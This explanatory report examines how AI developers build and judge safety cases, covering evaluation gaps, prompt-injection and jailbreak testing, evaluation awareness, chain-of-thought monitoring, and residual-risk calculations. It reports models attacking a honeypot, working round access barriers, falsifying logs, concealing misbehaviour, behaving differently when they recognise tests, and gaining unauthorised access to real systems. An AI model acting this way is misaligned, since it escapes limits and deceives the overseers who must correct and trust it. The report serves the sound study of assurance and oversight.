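The trial cannot show that, because with only nine successes, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI access cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

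A safety case needs data that rule out a large effect. A statistically non-significant result is not enough, because it means only that the data do not rule out zero effect. The developer would have to state in advance the largest uplift it considers tolerable and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some positive effect. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8 per cent against 55.3) and about six days sooner. A modest uplift therefore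 seems more likely than none.

The trial also differs from a real attack. Success was easier because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and the researchers split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and a more skilled user might have got much more help. The models date from mid-2025 and include Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added in August. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 could reuse their design but would need to collect its own results.

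The same models had done very well on written biology tests, some of them better than experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of mismatch between test results and real-world results an evaluation gap. Such a gap can also make a model look safer than it is. In one study the report cites, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Evaluators can make a test more representative by using real people, real tools or tasks taken from actual traffic. This costs more, and Hong and colleagues' eight weeks is a long time for a company that wants to release a model.

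### Safeguard and alignment tests

The results of safeguard tests depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. For Astra's system card, the security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in outside content, such as a web page, to redirect the model. It estimated an 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of similar attacks in OpenAI's own tests. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two sets of attacks differ, but a per-attempt rate makes a safeguard look stronger than it is when an attacker can try repeatedly. A safety case should include the assumed number of attempts.

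A safeguard may also work only against attacks like those used to train it. OpenAI therefore generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker model it had not used for training data. This is a fair check on whether the training generalises, though human attackers may differ from any automated one. OpenAI ran these tests without the released product's filters, so the tests measure only one layer of protection.

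Alignment tests check for unwanted behaviour that no user asked for. OpenAI built one after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on hard hacking problems. The test gives a model similar problems and places a honeypot, an easier target that the model should leave alone, in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

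OpenAI cautions that this honeypot result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. The same system card reports that when Astra met a barrier such as an access error during simulated office work, it tried to get round it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI again tested without the outer safeguards. But a reviewer who had seen only the honeypot result could have wrongly concluded that Astra respects restrictions.

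Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to learn much about a model outside the settings of the test. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

### Models that recognise tests

An alignment test is much less informative if the model can tell that it is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that this ability grew in OpenAI's o3 model during a training stage that rewarded it for solving hard problems, before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows up on this finding. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was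 in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during that stage, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model was not just calling everything an alignment test.

The follow-up covers a broader behaviour that OpenAI calls metagaming, reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that are not part of the task as given. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests, and more recent training runs showed a similar increase. It was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

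These figures count only what a model writes down. Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, using 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random conversation of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided the model answers honestly. Written remarks give a lower limit, so the true rate could lie within a wide range.

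It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests after its internal awareness of being tested was suppressed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting studies. In one, adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often a model took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models voiced awareness of being tested in fewer than 5 per cent of cases in every condition.

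An assessor may have to decide before researchers settle the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. Declining seems right when the developer has the burden of proof.

Li and colleagues propose that developers report an awareness score beside each safety result. The score would alert readers that the model may have recognised the test, but wouldn't prevent it from doing so. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did when it simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Researchers can also adjust the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on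 a model trained to behave differently in tests. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave in tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside assessors lack.

### Written reasoning and internals

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A plan to deceive in that text is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, because it may have left something out. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model will falsify logs. On this test, o3's misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between a late point in its problem-solving training and its release, and its metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning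 down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and calls for ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

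This affects some of OpenAI's other evidence. In the simulation on internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But the company identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so part of the drop could come from Astra writing less there that would reveal misbehaviour. This doubt applies less to the honeypot result because an attack on the honeypot is an action.

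Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that can use this activity to tell test-like contexts from real ones. A probe can show that the model represents the difference, but not that the model acts on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, methods for explaining a model's inner workings also need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Researchers can check such methods on a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have the property in question. If a method can't find awareness of being tested where researchers know it exists, its failure to find any in a commercial model is weak evidence that the model has none.

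### Incident and usage records

Records of real use show how a model behaves outside artificial tests, but they don't exist before a new model's first release and contain only what someone noticed. A short list of incidents could mean that the model behaves well or that the monitoring is poor.

METR's report on Sol discusses incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the model misbehaved and tried to conceal it. METR found these somewhat reassuring because the faults were fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught them, which suggests that it would also catch worse ones. If future models show far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. This argument is reasonable, and it means that a developer cannot use a falling number of incidents as evidence of safety without also showing that its monitoring still works.

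One way to show this is to replay old incidents. OpenAI put a model with new safeguards back into a small set of internal settings where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company could replay only cases it already knew about, so the exercise gives little information about kinds of misbehaviour the company had never noticed.

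## How confidence in an assurance case is judged

A reviewer who has read the argument and checked the evidence still has to decide how much to believe the top-level claim. That takes three judgements: whether the claim would follow if the statements supporting it were true, whether the evidence gives good reason to think they are true, and how much doubt remains. A case can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the village's argument for its footbridge might be logically valid but rest on an unreliable sandbag test, run in the dark by a tired carpenter.

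Confidence also differs from risk, although people express both as probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts sun and is wrong one time in twenty. The 95 per cent describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather.

Doubt about the argument matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, and the reviewer is 95 per cent confident in the argument. Suppose also that the chance is one in a hundred if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent of doubt. To lower it, the developer needs a better argument, because claiming an even lower risk would barely change the total.

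### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is one of the most developed methods for judging confidence in an assurance case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess a case by its logic, by probability, by an active search for objections ("defeaters"), and by the doubts left at the end. They want the case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have considered objections so thoroughly that no credible one remains that could change the decision. Doubts that would not change the decision may remain.

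Judging confidence in an assurance case starts with its logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be valid in this strict sense. If the sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the claim above them, either the step is a mistake or a sub-claim is missing. For example, "the model failed every hacking test, so it cannot hack" becomes valid once the author adds that the tests cover every relevant attack and that the model was trying. Software can check most of the structure, but people have to judge whether the premises are true.

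To judge how strong a piece of evidence is, a reviewer compares belief in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. One measure is calculated by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then taking the logarithm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with invented figures in which a program passes its tests and is then 99.5 per cent likely to be correct. Most of that confidence comes from the belief held before the tests, when the program was already 98.5 per cent likely to be correct. The tests add little because an incorrect program would have passed them a third of the time.

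An alignment test adds little to confidence in an assurance case when the model recognises the test, because a clean result is about as likely from a model that behaves well only for the test as from a safe model. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and its logarithm is close to zero.

Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a score called a Baconian probability, which is the number of resolved defeaters set beside the total. A case that has resolved seven out of eight scores 7|8. Because the remaining defeater could be trivial or fatal, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

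Authors record any doubts they cannot remove. Each must pose little risk by itself, and the authors must also consider how many similar doubts there are. Ten minor warnings from a program that scans code for errors may be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a red team makes *n* attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

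A thousand attempts without a success are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 successes in a million comparable attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. The red team would need about 30 million attempts without a success to lower the upper bound to one in ten million.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and represent real use. Attackers undermine both assumptions. If a red team's thousand prompts are rewordings of fifty ideas, they may give little more information than fifty attempts, and the bound rises to around 6 per cent. Real attackers also change their approach after each failure instead of drawing prompts at random from the red team's list, and once one finds a prompt that works, everyone can copy it. The success rate may then be close to 100 per cent until the developer fixes the problem,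 even though the original test found no successful attacks. For safeguards, it is probably more useful to report how much effort skilled attackers needed to find their first success.

Test results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model completes a thousand trials without a failure, but recognises nine in ten of them as tests and behaves unusually well in those. Only about a hundred trials then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per cent. That bound also assumes that the tests it did not recognise resemble real use. If the model recognises every test, running more of them does not help.

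### Combining confidence across sub-claims

Small doubts add up quickly when a claim needs several sub-claims to be true. If the sub-claims are independent, the product method multiplies the confidence in each to get the chance that all of them are true. For five sub-claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, that chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

If the five claims are not independent, the worst case is that no two can fail together. The five doubts of 5 per cent then add up to 25 per cent, and joint confidence falls to 75 per cent. Dependence can also help, since joint confidence stays at 95 per cent if all five would fail together or not at all. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total doubt from 100 per cent, which gives a lower bound on joint confidence however the claims are related. It does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does.

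Confidence in the overall claim depends much more on the number of sub-claims than on the method used to combine them. With twenty sub-claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 36 per cent, while adding the doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of zero.

### Applying Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the cyber inability template by writing the argument it leaves out of the branch about novel attacks. They claim that the developer takes the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the system, with a side-claim that no time passes between these steps. They also argue from history that seven days is too short for such an attack to cause more than $1 billion in losses. They invented the details for illustration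 and do not present the argument as a strong one.

They then raised two defeaters: past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers under commercial pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. They expected the first defeater to stand, which should have ended the case. To continue the exercise, they assumed that only a minor doubt about the speed of detection remained.

Next they assigned made-up probabilities, which gave confidence of 48 per cent in detection, 81 per cent in revision and 56 per cent in withdrawal after allowing for side-claims. Multiplying these together, and then by 80 per cent for the claim that there are no delays, gives about 17 per cent. Adding up the doubts instead and subtracting the total from 100 per cent gives a figure below zero, which they report as zero. They found that 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3 per cent confidence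 in each of its seven elements. This fragment is a small part of one branch of a case about one type of harm.

A real assurance case needs probabilities that someone can defend. To get them, Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers and estimates again. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. In the final estimate, they gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

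As a check on the procedure, the panel gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters on these questions, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But its answers were also less extreme, and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling which events will happen.

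The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to stand. It put seven between 62 and 73 per cent, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get past fine-tuning, at 19 per cent. Ten repeats of the procedure gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in its favour because a third party could reproduce the result. But reproducible answers can still be wrong, and fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who had studied the problem separately. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from AI.

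Some difficulties would remain even with a better panel. There is little data on whether executives would withdraw a profitable product. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much evidence or overall confidence is enough. It also requires a risk assessment for each remaining doubt, which is hardly possible for unknown kinds of attack. Each extra sub-claim adds some doubt, so a more thorough case ends up with lower calculated confidence.

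Barrett and colleagues conclude that the confidence figures are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. In their example, answering the objection about undetected attacks would raise confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while answering the one about shutdown would raise it only to 20 per cent, so a team with time for only one would gain more from answering the first. They think the most realistic goal is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them.

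Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives and regulators a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of agreement among experts and the numerical confidence, with a short text to explain it. They say the developer should define "unacceptable risk" and state what "the system" includes. It should also describe a risk as, for example, a 10 per cent chance of harm instead of a 90 per cent chance of no harm, because the second wording can encourage people to take the risk. A reviewer can add a signed statement explaining why they accept the case, which doubts they explored and what evidence would change their mind. Like Clymer and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues also want people outside the company to look for flaws in the case.

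### The dispute over numbers

Safety engineers were debating numerical estimates of confidence long before frontier AI. In a 2017 study, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed methods for quantifying confidence. According to Rushby (2017), they altered the inventors' published examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They also found that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples and did not test them in experiments or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system.

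Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods of judging confidence and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could capture the qualitative information in a piece of evidence.

Rushby replied that the twelve methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. Assurance 2.0 avoids this by calculating probabilities only after a case has passed the logical assessment. This order is sensible, but it does not make the probabilities more accurate.

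Some also argue that avoiding numbers is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Their opposite example is the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts methods for general use because the results were always very low and hardly depended on the structure of the argument. They now choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims support the claim above them. The following table shows some results for sub-claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

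| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100 per cent | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| They address the same concerns in overlapping ways | Take the highest | 90% |
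| They address the same concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100 per cent | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can give anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent. Critics could fairly say that the result depends mostly on the choice of row, and a developer has a reason to prefer the last one. For example, a company with three layers of safeguards might claim that they fail independently, although a single prompt could get past all three.

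The average makes sense if exactly one of the parts will turn out to matter, as when a system will run in one of several conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply it to arguments that divide a claim by hazard. But a developer has to prevent cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and its confidence that it will prevent all three cannot exceed its confidence for any one of them. With the figures in the table, that limit is 80 per cent, which is below the average.

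Bloomfield and Rushby say that the new method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. When they applied it to Barrett and colleagues' three steps, it gave about 22 per cent before allowing for delays, the same as the old product method. Each step depends on the one before it, so multiplying was correct, and the figure was low because of the invented probabilities.

### Confidence beyond the reach of testing

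Aircraft engineers have long needed more confidence than testing can supply. They must make catastrophic failures so unlikely that they expect none in the operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about one failure in a billion hours. If nothing else is known about a system that has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failing. Engineers would therefore have to test for around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

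Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected combining several separately written programs, because nobody could show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, and found that combining them helped but still could not establish such low rates.

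Yet aircraft have a very good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that engineers start out knowing how the system works and how carefully it was built. Conservative Bayesian inference turns this knowledge into a prior probability, for instance 95 per cent confidence that the software has no critical fault, and makes pessimistic assumptions about the other 5 per cent. Running for *n* hours without failure then makes it likely that the system will run for another 10*n* hours without a critical failure. Regulators can also allow a few aircraft to fly for a few months and use that experience to justify the next stage, so they do not need lifetime confidence at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, with both ideas, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

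Most of this confidence comes from the prior. Before any testing, the software already had at least a 95 per cent chance of running for 10*n* hours without failure. If a fault would make it fail at a constant rate, *n* hours of testing without failure raise the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10*n* hours to only about 96 per cent.

This makes the approach hard to transfer to frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that engineers normally show that a system meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour. People also keep finding ways past the safeguards of released models, so a reviewer has little basis for 95 per cent confidence that a new one has no critical fault. Gradual release can still provide useful evidence, but the first users may be vetted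 companies, and a first month without incidents among them is weak evidence of what will happen if later users include criminals.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend pairing a component that engineers cannot fully assure with one they can, such as a simple "guard" that checks actions as the system runs. A guard that blocks all network access could be simple enough to justify a high prior. Deciding whether an answer about chemistry would help someone build a weapon is much harder, and a guard that could do it would probably be another AI model that engineers cannot fully assure.

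## How the remaining risk is stated and who accepts it

Some risk remains no matter how careful the testing is. Someone has to write down how large that risk is, and the same person or someone else has to decide whether to accept it.

### What a residual-risk statement contains

Feakins and colleagues also want developers to set an acceptable level of risk. A usable statement of the remaining risk needs roughly the following elements, shown here with entries for an invented model.

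| Element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone with little expertise uses the model in a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in losses |
| Setting | Version 1.2, open to anyone with a paid account |
| Mitigations credited | Refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, account bans |
| Likelihood and severity, with uncertainty | 0.02 attacks a year, but possibly anything from 0.001 to 2, at about $1 billion each |
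| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model's weights, and attackers make 1,000 to 4,000 serious attempts a year |
| Risk owner | The head of security, who can suspend access without asking anyone |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 0.05 expected attacks a year, set by the board before testing began |
| Expiry | Six months after release |
| Triggers for review | More fine-tuning, a new tool, or a confirmed failure of the filters |

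If a safeguard turns out not to have worked, readers can use the list of credited mitigations to see which conclusions to withdraw. For example, the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, and retroactively worsened its rating for the risk that its models help make known chemical or biological weapons. The earlier rating had presumably given the classifiers too much credit.

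The company should set the acceptance criterion before it sees the results, because otherwise it can choose one that the model happens to meet. Its acceptance of the remaining risk should have an expiry date as well as triggers for review, so that the acceptance lapses even if no one notices a triggering event.

### A worked calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people make 2,000 serious attempts a year to use the model for an attack, 1 per cent of them get past the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 of those causes the harm. Then

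2,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.02 attacks a year,

or one every fifty years on average. If 5 per cent get past the safeguards, the result is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. Not much testing separates these two figures. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent attempts without a success put the rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, while 60 put it below 5 per cent.

Doubling any of the inputs doubles the result, so the input the developer knows least about contributes the most uncertainty. The table shows how the result changes when each input is varied alone and when all three are varied together.

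| Input | Plausible range | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1,000 to 4,000 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% to 5% | 0.02 to 0.1 |
| Share of those that cause the harm | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.002 to 0.2 |
| All three | | 0.001 to 2 |

Most of the uncertainty in the overall estimate comes from the share of successful evasions that lead to harm. Red-teaming the safeguards provides almost no information about this share, because it depends on the attackers' skill and their targets' defences. Even if the developer established that exactly 1 per cent of attempts get past the safeguards, the overall estimate would still range from 0.001 to 0.4.

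Uncertainty can also raise the expected number of attacks. Suppose the developer thinks the safeguards probably let 1 per cent through, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 20 per cent. The average is then 2.9 per cent, and the expected number of attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.058 a year, although the developer's best guess is still 1 per cent.

### From red-team effort to a decision

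A single percentage also doesn't show how hard attackers had to work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) instead measures the time it takes to get past safeguards. Without safeguards, the paper's hypothetical assistant would give meaningful help with a large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the assistant is incapable of it. The developer claims instead that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, T, which might be a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage a year.

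Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to the harm. Red-team members, paid according to their success, try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester gets fulfilled against the time spent. The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts, but lets them continue and adds to their time the delay that a ban would cause an attacker. It estimates this delay in a separate test.

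The developer then feeds these curves into an "uplift model", which covers novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts estimate the yearly number of attempts (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long attackers are willing to spend (the distribution *f*(*t*)), and the chance of success after spending time *t* (*p*(*t*)). The yearly risk is

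R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. Safeguards lower it by making each stage take longer. As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected assistant, so that collecting them would take 20 days. If safeguards add 60 days, the attacker has to wait until day 80 for the chance of success they would have had on day 20, and anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

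The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, T. Testing continues after release, and if a forecast shows the risk exceeding T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross T because attackers need time to use what they have gained. A month would be too long for harms that take only days, which they leave as an open question.

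This improves on reporting a red team's success rate and leaving the decision-maker to guess what it means. But Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's six assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, but more people might try if the assistant were more helpful. The only evidence their outline lists for the model's assumptions and parameters is expert assessment. They describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that setting them too cautiously could cause false alarms.

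The model is probably most reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards on one assistant, because the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both and cancel out of the ratio between the two risks. Comparing a risk with T still depends on both quantities. The paper also does not specify a value for T, suggesting only that the developer convert the risk levels in its safety framework into numbers.

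### Rules for accepting a risk

A fixed threshold is the simplest rule, and choosing the number is the hardest part. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for safety cases showing that misuse risk is "tolerably low", which could mean many different numbers. Two illustrative thresholds from 2024 are far apart. Buhl and colleagues used one in ten million a year, and Clymer's earlier paper used 0.1 per cent for a deployment window. Assuming a one-year window, the invented model above would meet the looser threshold if fewer than 1 in 2,000 attempts got past the safeguards. About 6,000 independent attempts without a success could show that. The stricter threshold would require a rate below 1 in 20 million, and about 60 million such attempts to show it. Both calculations also assume that the other two inputs are known.

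A threshold on expected harm also treats one death a year as equal to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths. Many people would consider the second much worse, and some regulators set separate limits for large accidents. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a limit intended for industrial sites: the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year. An AI model that caused such accidents at a rate of 0.02 a year would exceed that limit by a factor of 100.

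British safety law also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the Court of Appeal's test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a company may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so the company must still take a precaution that costs somewhat more than it saves. This gives a developer a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met a threshold.

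The test needs an estimate of the risk, however. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the number of $1 billion attacks:

- At 0.02 attacks a year, it saves $10 million. The cost is twice the benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion, so the developer should probably pay.
- At 0.2, it saves $100 million, and the developer clearly has to pay.
- At 0.002, it saves $1 million, and the developer could reasonably refuse.

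All three rates lie within the range in the table, so the same safeguard could be compulsory or optional depending on the rate, which nobody can measure well. If the harm could include human extinction, which has no agreed price, almost any precaution passes the test, including not releasing the model.

A third rule is to compare the model with a baseline, as in the comparison pattern of Lee and colleagues. They note that AI safety discussions often come before any harm has occurred, so writers infer its severity instead of observing it. They think an explicit comparison can make such judgements more consistent. This works well for a system that evaluates tenders, because the old process has a record of mistakes. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the developer has to estimate the difference in risk from two guesses.

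Marginal risk is a version of this rule in which the baseline is the models already on the market. It is partly sensible, because withholding a model that adds no danger would deprive people of its benefits without protecting anyone. But the baseline rises with every release. If each new model may add 10 per cent to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply it by about 2.6 without any developer breaking the rule. The baseline could also fall if a competitor withdrew a model or improved its safeguards, so a developer that relies on this argument should review it when that happens. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing their assistant with a world in which the developer does not deploy it, provided that the experts do not assume attackers in that world would use a rival's model instead.

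### How Anthropic words its conclusions

Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the "sabotage risk" of its Claude Opus 4 model, meaning the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a number. The report, which METR reviewed, was practice for later models, and no release depended on it.

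The conclusion that the risk is "very low" is much less precise than the conditions for reconsidering it. Those conditions include a new model with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as its predecessor, and a relevant deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of what the model does. Anthropic found that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. An outsider with access to the facts could check that finding, but could not check the "very low" conclusion in the same way.

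In 2026, Anthropic continued to label alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low" even as its assessment of that risk rose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, also uses "very low" in its summary. A fuller wording, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, adds that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. The two lowest labels are also easy to confuse. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records a correction from "low" to "very low" on 25 June, sixteen days after publication.

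Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside test environment was misconfigured. In a fourth, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The models were running without their cyber safeguards in all four incidents.

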